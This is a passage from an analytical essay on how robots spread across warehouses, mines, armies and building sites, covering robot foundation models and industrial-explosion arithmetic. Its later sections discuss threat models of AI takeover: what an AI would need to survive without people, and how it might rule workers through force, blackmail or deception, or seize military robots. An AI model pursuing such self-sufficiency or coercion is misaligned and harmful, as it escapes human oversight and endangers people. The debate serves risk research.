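The formula assumes that the buyer knows *q* in advance, but buyers rarely do in unpredictable settings. A mining company can test a truck on the roads it will use for years, whereas a builder may learn how often a robot fails only after paying for it, and the failure rate may change at the next site. The Australian department says that companies struggle to find information on costs and installation times, and that many small businesses hesitate because they expect high entry costs.

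Automation is also easier where one owner controls the site. According to Brundrett, driverless trucks developed faster in mines than driverless cars did on roads because a mine can cheaply install a fixed receiver that corrects satellite positions, and because one system can communicate with every vehicle. When Brundrett wrote, however, each manufacturer's system could direct only its own trucks, so a mine that chose one supplier's driverless trucks could not add another's.

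The buyer's *q* includes only the failures it has to pay for, so a robot could pass the test while endangering bystanders such as pedestrians. This is one reason governments regulate driverless vehicles more strictly on public roads than in mines. Regulation can also speed up adoption, as China's rules for coal mines do.

Replacement cycles affect how quickly a better robot spreads once it exists. A mine that has just bought manned trucks may keep them for seven years or more, unless it can convert them. Caterpillar is targeting more than 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025). Military robots at the front have short working lives, which makes them expensive but lets an army replace its whole fleet with a new model within months, if factories can keep up. Factories sometimes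 can't keep up with orders. Australian companies, for example, have reported waits of up to 36 months for some industrial robot arms.

Labour shortages can make *w* misleading. The formula values a worker at the going rate, but the loss from an unfilled job can be much larger than a salary. A mine that can't find drivers loses the ore they would have moved, and a brigade that can't find infantry may lose its position.

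Finally, the formula compares a robot with a worker, but an army also compares its robots with the enemy's. A general who expects a rival to field a million drones may want a million too, even if each one fails the formula's test. Companies also copy their competitors, but a company that keeps buying machines that lose money will eventually run out of cash, while a government can keep buying them for much longer. Rivalry doesn't increase spending on every machine equally, though, as the Pentagon's small budget for ground robots shows.

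### What research on adoption shows

If robots spread mainly according to what they can technically do, construction shouldn't be far behind warehousing. *The Economic Impact of Robotics & Autonomous Systems Across UK Sectors* (Herr, Godel and colleagues, 2021), a study for the British government, compared the tasks machines could do with those they were likely to do by 2035.

| UK sector | Robots per million hours worked, 2020 | Tasks machines could do by 2035 | Tasks expected to be automatic by 2035 |
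|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse logistics | 3.3 | 52% | 14% |
| Food and drink manufacturing | 1.6 | 45% | 4% |
| Energy and infrastructure | 0.2 | 39% | 1% |
| Construction | Under 0.1 | 38% | Under 1% |
| Agriculture | Under 0.1 | 30% | 1% |

Warehouses have only about 1.4 times the technical potential of construction, but their expected automation is more than 14 times as high. Herr and colleagues attribute construction's slow progress to a fragmented industry with low margins, complex sites and tasks, difficulties with people and robots working together, cultural resistance, and a shortage of digital skills. The formula leaves out most of these factors.

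Evidence from the other sectors also suggests that predictability matters. Food factories have fewer robots than car factories partly because food varies in shape and is hard to grip. According to the study, small holdings and unpredictable weather limit automation on farms, and policy can't feasibly change either.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two 2035 columns come from different methods. The expected figures extend forecasts of robot sales made in 2020, while the potential figures come from a separate estimate of which jobs machines could do. The difference in methods may therefore explain part of the gap between them. The study also leaves out mining and the armed forces, and discusses barriers only briefly. The 2020 column does not rely on forecasts, and it shows at least a 33-fold difference between warehouses and construction.

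Research on factories gives better evidence about labour shortages and scale. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) found that countries with faster-ageing populations adopted more industrial robots, and argues that the cause was a shortage of middle-aged workers for manual jobs. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found that Spanish manufacturers that already had higher output and productivity were more likely to go on to adopt robots. This would be expected if set-up costs are high, because large firms can spread them over more work.

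A labor shortage alone isn't enough to automate a sector. Builders in Australia want robots partly because they lack skilled workers, according to the Australian department, yet construction still has few robots. A shortage raises the left side of the formula, but a contractor also has to find a robot that works on its sites and enough work to keep it busy.

### Three ways to rank the sectors

Warehouses, mines, armed forces and building sites rank differently depending on the measure. The rankings below rest partly on judgement, because nobody collects comparable figures for all four.

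| Sector | Machines in use | Autonomy | Share of work, leading users | Share of work, whole sector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses | 1st | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| Mines | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Armed forces | 2nd | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| Building sites | 4th | 3rd | 4th | 4th |

Warehouses have the most robots in service, with more than a million at Amazon alone. Armed forces come second because of their aerial drones. They would come first in a ranking by machines delivered each year, since Ukraine and Russia use drones by the million, but most attack drones fly only once. Building sites come last, not counting survey drones.

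Counting only ground robots, Ukraine may have fewer machines working at any one time than the roughly 6,000 to 8,000 driverless trucks in the world's mines. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to the front in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute, and Griessel reports that the army may receive 50,000 in 2026. But about 1,800 robots making 18 trips each a month could have carried out all the missions Ukraine recorded in November, as could about 6,400 making five trips each.

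The autonomy ranking reflects how much human attention each machine needs while it works. Shelf-carrying robots need very little and mining trucks need some. A building-site robot can often do its one task alone, but a worker has to bring it to the right place. Ukraine's ground robots usually need a driver the whole time, and the Transatlantic Dialogue Center considers stable connections, reliability and survival more pressing than full autonomy. If the ranking reflected how difficult the surroundings are, mining trucks would rank above warehouse robots, which work on flat floors with almost no people around.

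Armed forces have the largest share of work done by machines only in the most intensive parts of the war in Ukraine. Ground robots make up to 90% of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, according to Bidochko, and the Modern War Institute gives the same share for the cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. Driverless mines come next because machines do all their haulage, while people still do most of the picking and packing at Amazon. The shares are much smaller across whole sectors. Only 4.2% of the world's main mining machines were autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely operated in late 2025, and most armies hardly use ground robots. Warehouses' first place in the last column is the least certain of all these rankings.

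The military-first and civilian-first paths count only robots that AI controls, so the first two columns matter most for distinguishing the paths. Civilian industry is ahead in both columns, although nearly all of its machines run narrow software.

### Does the war in Ukraine say anything about peacetime armies?

Ukraine's army is fighting for its country's survival, and the formula partly supports the objection that armies at peace have no comparable reason to buy robots. In peacetime, *p* falls to roughly the risk in a civilian job, and *h* falls almost to zero because an army keeps its soldiers on the payroll in case of war. A robot that carries water across a training ground therefore saves almost nothing.

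But armies buy most of their equipment for wars they hope to avoid. In the front-line case, each robot saves about $25,000 more than it costs to operate before the enemy destroys it. Suppose an army stores $12,000 robots that stay usable for ten years, which works out to $1,200 a year each. If the army puts the chance of war at 5% a year, the expected saving is about $1,250 per robot per year, so the purchase roughly breaks even. With *V* at $14.2 million, it would be worthwhile even if the chance of war were 1 in 500 a year.

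A military robot bought today could be obsolete in well under ten years. This is a reason to keep a small stock, trained units and factories that can expand production quickly, and it may partly explain why peacetime fleets stay small even when generals are convinced that robots are useful.

Other armies are paying attention to Ukraine's ground robots. Shephard Media's *NATO's Crystal Arrow factors in Ukrainian UGV lessons as European interest grows* describes a NATO exercise that uses lessons from them. According to War on the Rocks, a US Army assessment of Khartiia's robot-only assault recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones. In *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned*, Luber and Navas (2025) argue for using autonomous ground vehicles in US military logistics and combat.

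Many more armies are interested in robots than have large fleets of them. The objection is right about speed, since Ukraine learns within weeks which robots survive, while a peacetime army may spend years testing them against an imagined enemy. War on the Rocks argues that other armies can copy the system behind Ukraine's results, including common standards, trained operators, repair close to the front and purchases tied to verified use. They will probably also automate supply before combat, because moving loads would be easier for robots than fighting in most large wars.

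A peacetime army also does work that resembles civilian work. Its depots are warehouses, and it can close roads and train every driver on its bases, much as a mining company can at a mine. Robots in these places would face no jamming or enemy fire, so they could be more autonomous than robots at the front. The army could buy many of them from companies that already supply warehouses and mines.

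## How robotics progress spreads between sectors

Which sector automates first matters little if an advance in one reaches the others within months. If it takes ten years, the first sector could have a large fleet long before the rest. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, lists the spillover between self-driving cars, drones, industrial robots and humanoids as an open question. The speed seems to depend mostly on whether parts, software, training data, or the people who know how to use them have to spread.

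### Parts and factories

Robots in different sectors share many parts, including motors, batteries, cameras and chips. A factory that makes motors for hobby drones can sell the same motors to an army.

In Ukraine, consumer drone technology spread to the military in months rather than years because the parts already worked. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, volunteers bought thousands of DJI Mavics, Chinese drones made for photographers, for soldiers to use in reconnaissance. First-person-view (FPV) drones came from a hobby in which pilots race small quadcopters while wearing video goggles. Ukrainian workshops bought the same kinds of motors, flight controllers and cameras, mostly from China, and added explosives. DJI stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but traders kept bringing its drones in from other countries.

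China gains most from parts shared between sectors. It makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and more than 90% of the strongest type of permanent magnet, which most robot motors need. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for one version of Tesla's Optimus humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. This dependence gives China a way to slow robot production in other countries. After China began requiring export licences for some magnets in April 2025, Elon Musk said that the rules had affected Optimus and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes.

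China's lead is not complete. Many Chinese robots use chips from the American company Nvidia, and Japanese firms are still strong in precision gears. However, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, describes an industry report that credits the country with a full supply chain, including key chips.

Sectors that use the same parts can also compete for them. If armies suddenly buy millions more motors, warehouses may have to wait for theirs, although larger factories should eventually make motors cheaper for everyone.

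### How engineers train a robot foundation model

A robot foundation model could spread between sectors much more easily than software written for one job, such as driving a mine truck.

The start-up Physical Intelligence built a foundation model with about 5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. As Ai, Amin and colleagues explain in *π0.7*, the engineers started with a Google vision-language model already trained on images and text, then added a smaller network to produce movements.

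Much of the training data consists of episodes in which a person typically steers a robot through a task, such as folding a towel, while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and every command. During training, the model receives the images, the positions and a written instruction, and predicts the commands that came next. It predicts 50 at a time, or one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then the model predicts again from new images.

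Many developers use a method called flow matching to avoid predicting the average movement, which would often fail. If half the episodes reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average knocks the cup over. In flow matching, the computer blends a recorded movement *A* with random noise *ε* to get (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*, where *τ* is between 0 and 1. The model learns to estimate *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control a robot, the model starts with fresh noise and follows its estimated direction in a few steps. Different starting noise can produce a movement to the left or right of the cup, but should rarely produce one through the middle.

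Physical Intelligence also trains on clumsy and failed episodes. It labels them with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and later instructs the robot to work at quality 5 without mistakes. In a laundry test, models trained with these labels kept improving as the engineers added worse episodes, while models trained without them could get worse. A large fleet can therefore provide useful training data even when its robots fail.

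### Why movement data is scarce

Language models learn from text that people wrote for other reasons, but hardly anyone had a reason to record how a robot's joints move during tasks such as laundry. A Stanford University review compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train one language model with about a million episodes (recorded attempts at a task) in the largest robot datasets. An episode contains much more information than a token, so the real gap is smaller than these numbers suggest, but still very large.

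The substitutes for data recorded on robots all have problems. Videos of people are plentiful, but they don't show which commands would make a robot do the same thing. Simulators model friction and delicate objects poorly, as the blogger ameliakmichael explains. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, collected data without robots by having people do tasks with handheld grippers that record movement. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports more than 100,000 hours of this data.

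More training data helps robots handle unfamiliar settings. When the Chinese robot maker AgiBot increased its training data from 300 to 30,000 hours, success on 100 tasks in such settings rose from 17.1% to 44.1%, according to *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), though the robot still failed more than half the time.

The shortage of data probably also explains why robot models are small. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the largest manipulation models, which control arms and hands, typically use about 1% of the computing power of frontier models in other fields. Many of these manipulation models come from laboratories that also train much bigger models, so access to chips is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If data became plentiful, these laboratories could scale up their robot models quickly.

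That comparison dates from August 2025, and developers have since found a partial way around the shortage. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a robot model on a general model with 552 billion parameters and trained only the part that produces movements. In one simulated test, it succeeded 87.8% of the time after 10 demonstrations per task, while a model with 2 billion parameters needed 50 to reach 85.6%. On a real robot, the large model plugged in a charger in nine of ten attempts and the small one in four, though ten attempts is a small sample.

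Epoch AI counts the computing power behind general models that help control a robot, so by its measure systems like this one could narrow the gap without anyone collecting more robot data. But this system needs four data-centre chips, which a warehouse can keep in a server room connected to its robots. A robot on the front line may lose its connection, so this kind of progress could reach armies later than warehouses.

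General models can also control robots directly, but they are often too slow. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total, and the simulation had to keep pausing. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that when the model was allowed more steps, it could detect its failed actions and try again, and it beat earlier methods by wide margins. For now, direct control suits tasks in which the robot and its surroundings stay stable while the model computes the next action.

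### Does data from one robot help another?

Training a robot on other robots' data usually helps when it has little data of its own. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a model trained on pooled data from 22 kinds of robot. The model beat the original method in four of five settings with little data, but where data was plentiful, it did not beat a model trained on one robot's own data. Similarly, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) found that humanoids, which had the least data, gained most from other robots' data.

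Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms in 80% of attempts, although the company had no recordings of those arms folding laundry. It had recorded that task mostly on small, much lighter arms. Ten expert human operators, also folding shirts with the heavy arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. The model used a different grip, which suited the larger arms better. In AgiBot's experiment, a robot that supplied less than 2% of the data improved from 13.4% to 31.1% as the total amount of data grew.

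Data from human movements can help too. *EWAM* (2026) reports that training first on human data raised the success rate on a different robot from 36.2% to 66.9%. But *UniWAM* (2026) found that human video made results worse when the dataset was small.

Pooling data from different robots can also make some of them perform worse. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), two-legged robots got much worse when they were trained together with other robots and the dataset contained many poor attempts. Four-legged robots, which supplied most of the data, tended to benefit. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (2026) describes earlier results on manipulation as mixed, and often not much better than training on the robot's own data.

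These experiments moved skills between robots with arms, or between robots that walk. They did not test whether learning to haul ore helps a robot cross a muddy field, or whether drone footage helps an arm repair a pump. The results are therefore better evidence that progress will spread from factories to warehouses than from armies to building sites.

Companies also have to be willing to share their data. Weave, which makes laundry-folding robots, let Physical Intelligence train a model on its data, and the model needed half as many human interventions per load. An army may be much less willing to hand over recordings that show where its robots go and how they fail.

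### Engineers and firms

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry travelled just over seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course, and Stanford's car won $2 million. A third contest in 2007 added traffic and junctions, and Carnegie Mellon University won it. Google hired leading members of both teams for the self-driving project that became Waymo. One of those hires, Chris Urmson, later co-founded the driverless lorry company Aurora.

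The armed forces gained much less. Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be uncrewed by 2015, and the Army never came close. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, 15 years after Stanford's win. Many of the engineers trained by competing for military prizes, but civilian companies paid for the long, expensive work of making the cars reliable. This is only partial evidence about what happens when the military automates first, because DARPA was funding research rather than buying a fleet.

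A company that serves both markets, as Kodiak does, can shorten the delay because it can apply lessons from one market to the other without anyone changing jobs.

### Humanoids

Humanoid robots are meant to work wherever people can, using the same stairs, doors and tools. If one robot design could work in warehouses, on building sites and in barracks, an improvement to it could spread to all three sectors at once.

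Sales are growing fast, but estimates differ widely. Suppliers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). For the first half of the year, TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100, and Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, cites nearly 25,000. The report that Tao and Zhang describe gives more than 40,000 from China alone. Some of the difference probably comes from definitions, such as whether a two-armed robot on wheels counts as a humanoid. Three of these sources put China's share at 95% or more.

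As in 2025, many of these robots don't replace workers. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and the production of training data made up over 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and service and guidance about 19%. That leaves at most about a fifth for factories, warehouses and everything else. TechNode reports that more than 70% went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but the two findings may be compatible if "commercial" includes entertainment, such as dance performances at shopping centres.

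Humanoid robots vary widely in price. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) lists Unitree's G1 at $13,500, 1X's Neo at $20,000 and Figure's newest model at $130,000. The G1 can lift only a few kilograms, while the Termit, a tracked Ukrainian supply robot that costs about the same, carries 300 kilograms. An army that needs to move water and ammunition would therefore do better with a tracked robot than a humanoid.

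Some humanoid robots do commercial factory work. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses them to plug connectors into battery packs, and says they work as fast as humans with 99% reliability. The cables bend, which makes the job harder, but the robots repeat the same task all day.

Military use of humanoids is at an earlier stage. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, is developing its Phantom humanoid for armed forces as well as factories, and reportedly sent two to Ukraine for trials in early 2026. Four-legged robots are further along. Chinese soldiers showed one with a rifle on its back at an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots between 2023 and 2025, about six times its humanoid sales, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

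### Which skills transfer

Navigation probably transfers best between sectors. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. They found robots navigating commercially in warehouses, on streets and underwater, while most manipulation beyond simple picking was still in the laboratory. A new sector may need new maps and some new data, but engineers can reuse most of the sensors and methods.

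Perception should also spread easily, because engineers can retrain a model on new images without touching a robot. But an army would need images of camouflaged vehicles, and its enemies would try to fool the software, which is rarely a problem in a warehouse.

Swarm coordination should transfer more easily from military to civilian use than the reverse. Central software directs warehouse robots and mine trucks, but jamming can cut military drones off from such software, so the drones need to divide up the work among themselves. The Ukrainian company Swarmer had software for this in combat by 2025, usually with about three drones at a time. Software that can cope with a broken network should also work on a good one, so civilian companies could adopt it.

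Dexterous repair and assembly may spread much more slowly, partly because robot hands have few sensors. Rivière and Denain knew of no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC, and they put furniture assembly at an early research stage. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares the roughly 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand with 17 and 94 sensors in two robot hands. New software can't add the missing sensors to robots already in use.

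A reader of that essay objects that people can tidy a messy house with remotely operated robots, so existing robot hands must be good enough for many jobs if the AI is as skilled as the operator. The shirt-folding test supports this, at least for cloth and simple grippers. Repair is harder because the damage is different each time, and a mechanic often has to work by touch, out of any camera's view.

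The order of automation therefore matters more for robots that handle objects than for vehicles. Factories and warehouses with many robot arms produce recordings of gripping and assembly, whereas supply robots and attack drones mostly produce recordings of driving and flying. An army could have the world's largest fleet of AI-controlled machines and still need human mechanics to keep it running. It would probably depend on civilian industry for robots that can repair or build other robots.

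## What an AI would need in order to survive without people

AI systems depend on repair as much as an army's robots do. A model runs on chips in a data centre, and the chips, cooling and power supply all wear out. For now, people replace them. To survive without people, an AI would need machines to do that work and more machines to make the spare parts.

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes testing whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Passing depends on which machines are in place as well as on what the AI can do. A model able to run a power station would fail if people still did the maintenance and there were no robots to take over. An AI that lasted ten years on spare chips from a warehouse and then shut down would also fail.

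### From the power station to the chip factory

If everyone died tonight, an AI's most urgent problem would be keeping the grid running, because most data centres have backup power for a few days at best. Coal and gas plants need fuel. Solar farms and dams could run longer unattended, but a storm would eventually bring down a line, and a robot would have to find the break, bring a new cable and climb the pylon.

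A chip shortage would develop more slowly. According to Cotra, to make more chips, robots might have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, and construct buildings and power sources. Better software could postpone the shortage, because more copies of a smaller model can run on the same chips, but those gains would eventually run out.

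Each link in this chain depends on the others, and people still do essential work in all of them.

| Link | What the AI would get from it | Work that people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity for chips and robots | Repair lines, overhaul power stations |
| Mining | Quartz, metals and fuel | Most loading, blasting and repairs |
| Chipmaking | Replacement and extra chips | Fix and adjust the production machines |
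| Construction | Data centres, factories, power stations | Nearly all of it |
| Transport | Parts and materials from other sites | Load lorries and drive most of them |
| Repair | Working machines in every other link | Nearly all of it |

Construction may hold back the other sectors. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving uses American data in which buildings and other structures make up about half the value of productive capital (*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, 2026). Yet building sites are less automated than mines, warehouses or armies.

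Nearly all the work an AI would have to do to survive without people is civilian. Armies have generators, lorries and workshops, but they buy their chips, steel and fuel from companies. An AI that seized all of Ukraine's ground robots could move supplies and lay mines, but it couldn't make chips. Automating civilian sectors first would therefore probably bring an AI closer to self-sufficiency than automating the military first, unless military orders paid for factories that could build robots for every kind of work.

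### Ruling people without replacing them

An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy its own supply of power and chips, so an AI that needed to keep running would have to become self-sufficient first. An AI indifferent to its own survival could cause a catastrophe without being self-sufficient.

An AI would need much less to control living people than to survive without them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay firmly in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Human conquerors have similarly ordered the staff of captured power stations to keep working. An AI might get people to obey through armed force, wages, blackmail or deception.

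The number of people an AI needs matters a great deal. In her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers. An AI that needed that many would have to keep much of an economy cooperating, and a large strike could shut it down. If it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough to keep it running. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole chain and track how the number of people needed changes.

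Cotra and Lee discuss a weaker milestone, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. The AI would supply the expertise, so it would need people who could follow instructions rather than trained chip engineers. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he doubts that a thousand people would be enough, and suggests tens of millions. He also hopes that people wouldn't put up with it.

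Some workers already take instructions from software. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where a system assigns the items people pick and pack. The workers might not notice if a hostile AI controlled that system. But they can leave, and their managers can switch the software off.

In replies to readers of the same newsletter, Lee argued that an AI would have trouble building an industrial base in secret. Large factories need permits, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and workers would wonder what they were making. A remote island would first need a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could start from nothing, but they matter less if companies have already built automated mines and factories openly, for profit.

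### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and could be within five. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree partly about whether the main obstacle is robots' bodies or the AI that controls them. Lee points to hands, since robots still struggle to apply exactly the right force. Cotra suspects that better AI could do much more with existing bodies, as happened with self-driving cars. Amputees' experience gives her view some support, because they have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch (Binder, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). Those workers could often use their other hand or ask a colleague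 for help, so the example doesn't show that hooks would be enough for every repair. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Durability worries Lee at least as much. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might need repairs after a few days. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week, a company will lose money on the robot. Lee thinks a hundred million to a billion affordable, repairable robots would be needed, and he would expect producing them to take 10 to 20 years even with a good prototype.

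A self-sufficient AI would need each repair robot to do more repair work before it broke down than other robots had to do to fix it, but it wouldn't need the robots to make a profit. This standard is easier to meet than profitability in that the AI could tolerate high costs, as Ukraine's army does, but harder in that no person could step in when several repair robots failed at once.

Another problem is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people never write down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work because doing so is profitable, and that more capable AI will be able to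 read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

Lee isn't sure that automating chip factory jobs would be very profitable, since factories have presumably automated most routine tasks already and keep people mainly to fix things. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is growing faster than production, so anything that helps factories expand is worth a lot. Her argument is convincing for chip factories but less so for their thousands of obscure suppliers, where automation would make less money. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of the suppliers' jobs, so her forecast depends heavily on those robots arriving soon.

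Lee's argument about remote sites is harder to answer. If a mine in Chile supplies an essential material and a robot can do 99% of the work there, someone still has to be in Chile for the remaining 1%. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. These jobs are so spread out that a small colony of helpers in one place couldn't do them. Even driverless mines need someone nearby to rescue a stopped truck. The argument is much weaker if the AI rules living people, because it could send some of them to these sites.

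Lee and Cotra also disagree about how well past progress in robotics predicts future progress. Lee reasons from delivery robots and self-driving cars, which human engineers improved slowly. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI will probably outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work by the early 2030s. She thinks such systems could direct people to build robots, and might need only a year or two more to make chips, gather raw materials and do repairs using only machines. She also thinks they might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this could happen but thinks it might take decades.

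Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoids companies make, what the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. Lee says a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he is wrong. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), and shipments have risen quickly since. This is some evidence for Cotra's view, but the evidence would be much stronger if most of the robots were replacing workers.

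### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is fast growth of the physical economy once robots can build more robots without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, expect it to start after AI has automated most thinking work and to go through three stages: AI-directed human labour, robot factories, and very small machines.

With AI-directed human labour, people do the physical work while AI tells them how. Someone who has never repaired a pump could wear a camera while an AI explains which bolt to loosen. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best manual workers are perhaps two to six times as productive as average ones, and that AI could bring most workers close to the best. The manual workforce might also double if office workers and subsistence farmers moved into factories. Multiplying these effects gives a gain of 4 to 12 times, before counting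 improvements in how firms are run. Their overall estimate is roughly tenfold.

One reader thought this estimate might be too high, doubting that the manual workforce could double quickly because many office workers would rather live on benefits. Another, the researcher David Manheim, argued that it could be too low if a few workers are far more productive than the rest. But even perfectly directed workers need materials and electricity. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double in an automated economy and another two years to double again. A tenfold rise in physical output would therefore probably take well over six years, unless factories used much less electricity per product.

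Robot factories could go further, because they produce more workers. Suppose a fleet of one million robots takes a year to double, and every three doublings make robots cheap enough to halve the doubling time. The first three doublings take three years and bring the fleet to 8 million. The next three take six months each, bringing it to 64 million after 4.5 years. Three more take three months each, bringing it to 512 million after 5.25 years.

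If the first doubling takes *T* years and the doubling time halves after every *k* doublings, the total time for any number of doublings can't exceed 2*kT* years. Here that is six years. The number of robots would be infinite by then, which is impossible, so some physical limit has to slow the growth sooner.

Both inputs are guesses. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots would take about a year, as opposed to a month or a decade. They had no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper as production grows, so the figure of three doublings comes from the economy as a whole. They consider anything from one to five likely. The results change a lot within that range:

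| First doubling | Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time to grow 512-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | About 2 years |
| 1 year | 3 | 5.25 years |
| 1 year | 5 | 7 years |
| 1 year | It never halves | 9 years |
| 2 years | 3 | 10.5 years |

Rapid growth in robot production wouldn't by itself show that robots are building robots, because production is starting from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière think humanoid production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand suddenly soared. That would be roughly 300 to 600 times the 2025 figure, and their estimate assumes that people still run the factories.

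Very small machines would come last. Davidson and Hadshar argue that small things are faster to build, and compare them with living creatures. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. They take days or weeks as a rough limit on how fast robots could double. One reader replied that well-designed machines might beat evolution. Nobody has built very small machines that could reproduce a modern economy, so this is the most speculative part of their account.

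### Materials, energy and building time

Binder tests the one-year doubling time with a different method, based on the US government's records of what each industry buys from the others. His model assumes that AI and robots can already do all human work, but that no other technology improves. The calculation finds the fastest rate *g* at which every industry can grow together:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

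Here *x* is the list of what each industry produces. *Ax* is the output that industries use up as materials and energy, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the new equipment needed for growth. In an economy with a single industry, if $100 of machinery makes $60 of extra machinery a year after covering materials and wear, *g* is 0.6 and the economy doubles in about 14 months.

After allowing for poorer ores and construction delays, Binder estimates that factories working at the pace of a national emergency would give a growth rate of 0.59 per year. The economy would then double every 1.2 years if people consumed nothing, or about every 20 months if they consumed half of what it made. Before these allowances, the model's doubling time is only a little over two years even if robots and computing are ten times as expensive. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* describes ways to grow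 faster with existing technology, such as leaving out everything in a factory that serves only human workers.

These speeds are for an economy already built to reproduce itself. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* explains that America makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery and metal, to grow that fast straight away. This is why electricity takes four years to double at first.

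**Materials.** One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers objected that robots need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as demand rose. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes and better ways to mine. Binder's estimates mostly support this for the first few doublings. The copper content of the average copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, but mining is such a small part of the economy that harder mining would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Aluminium could also replace copper in many uses. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil.

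Binder's estimates for metals stop at an economy ten times today's size, and he thinks the one for copper probably no longer holds at that size. The estimates therefore aren't evidence that the whole economy could grow several hundredfold. The number of robots alone could multiply much further because so few exist now, and even 512 million would be fewer than the world's cars.

**Energy.** Another reader pointed out that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than its panels repay the energy used to make them, which takes about a year with current panels. Doubling every three months, as in the arithmetic above, would require better panels or another source of energy. Someone replied that no law of physics requires such a long payback, since some plants double in days. Fossil fuels would avoid this limit for a while but would greatly damage the climate. Binder estimates that, at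 today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

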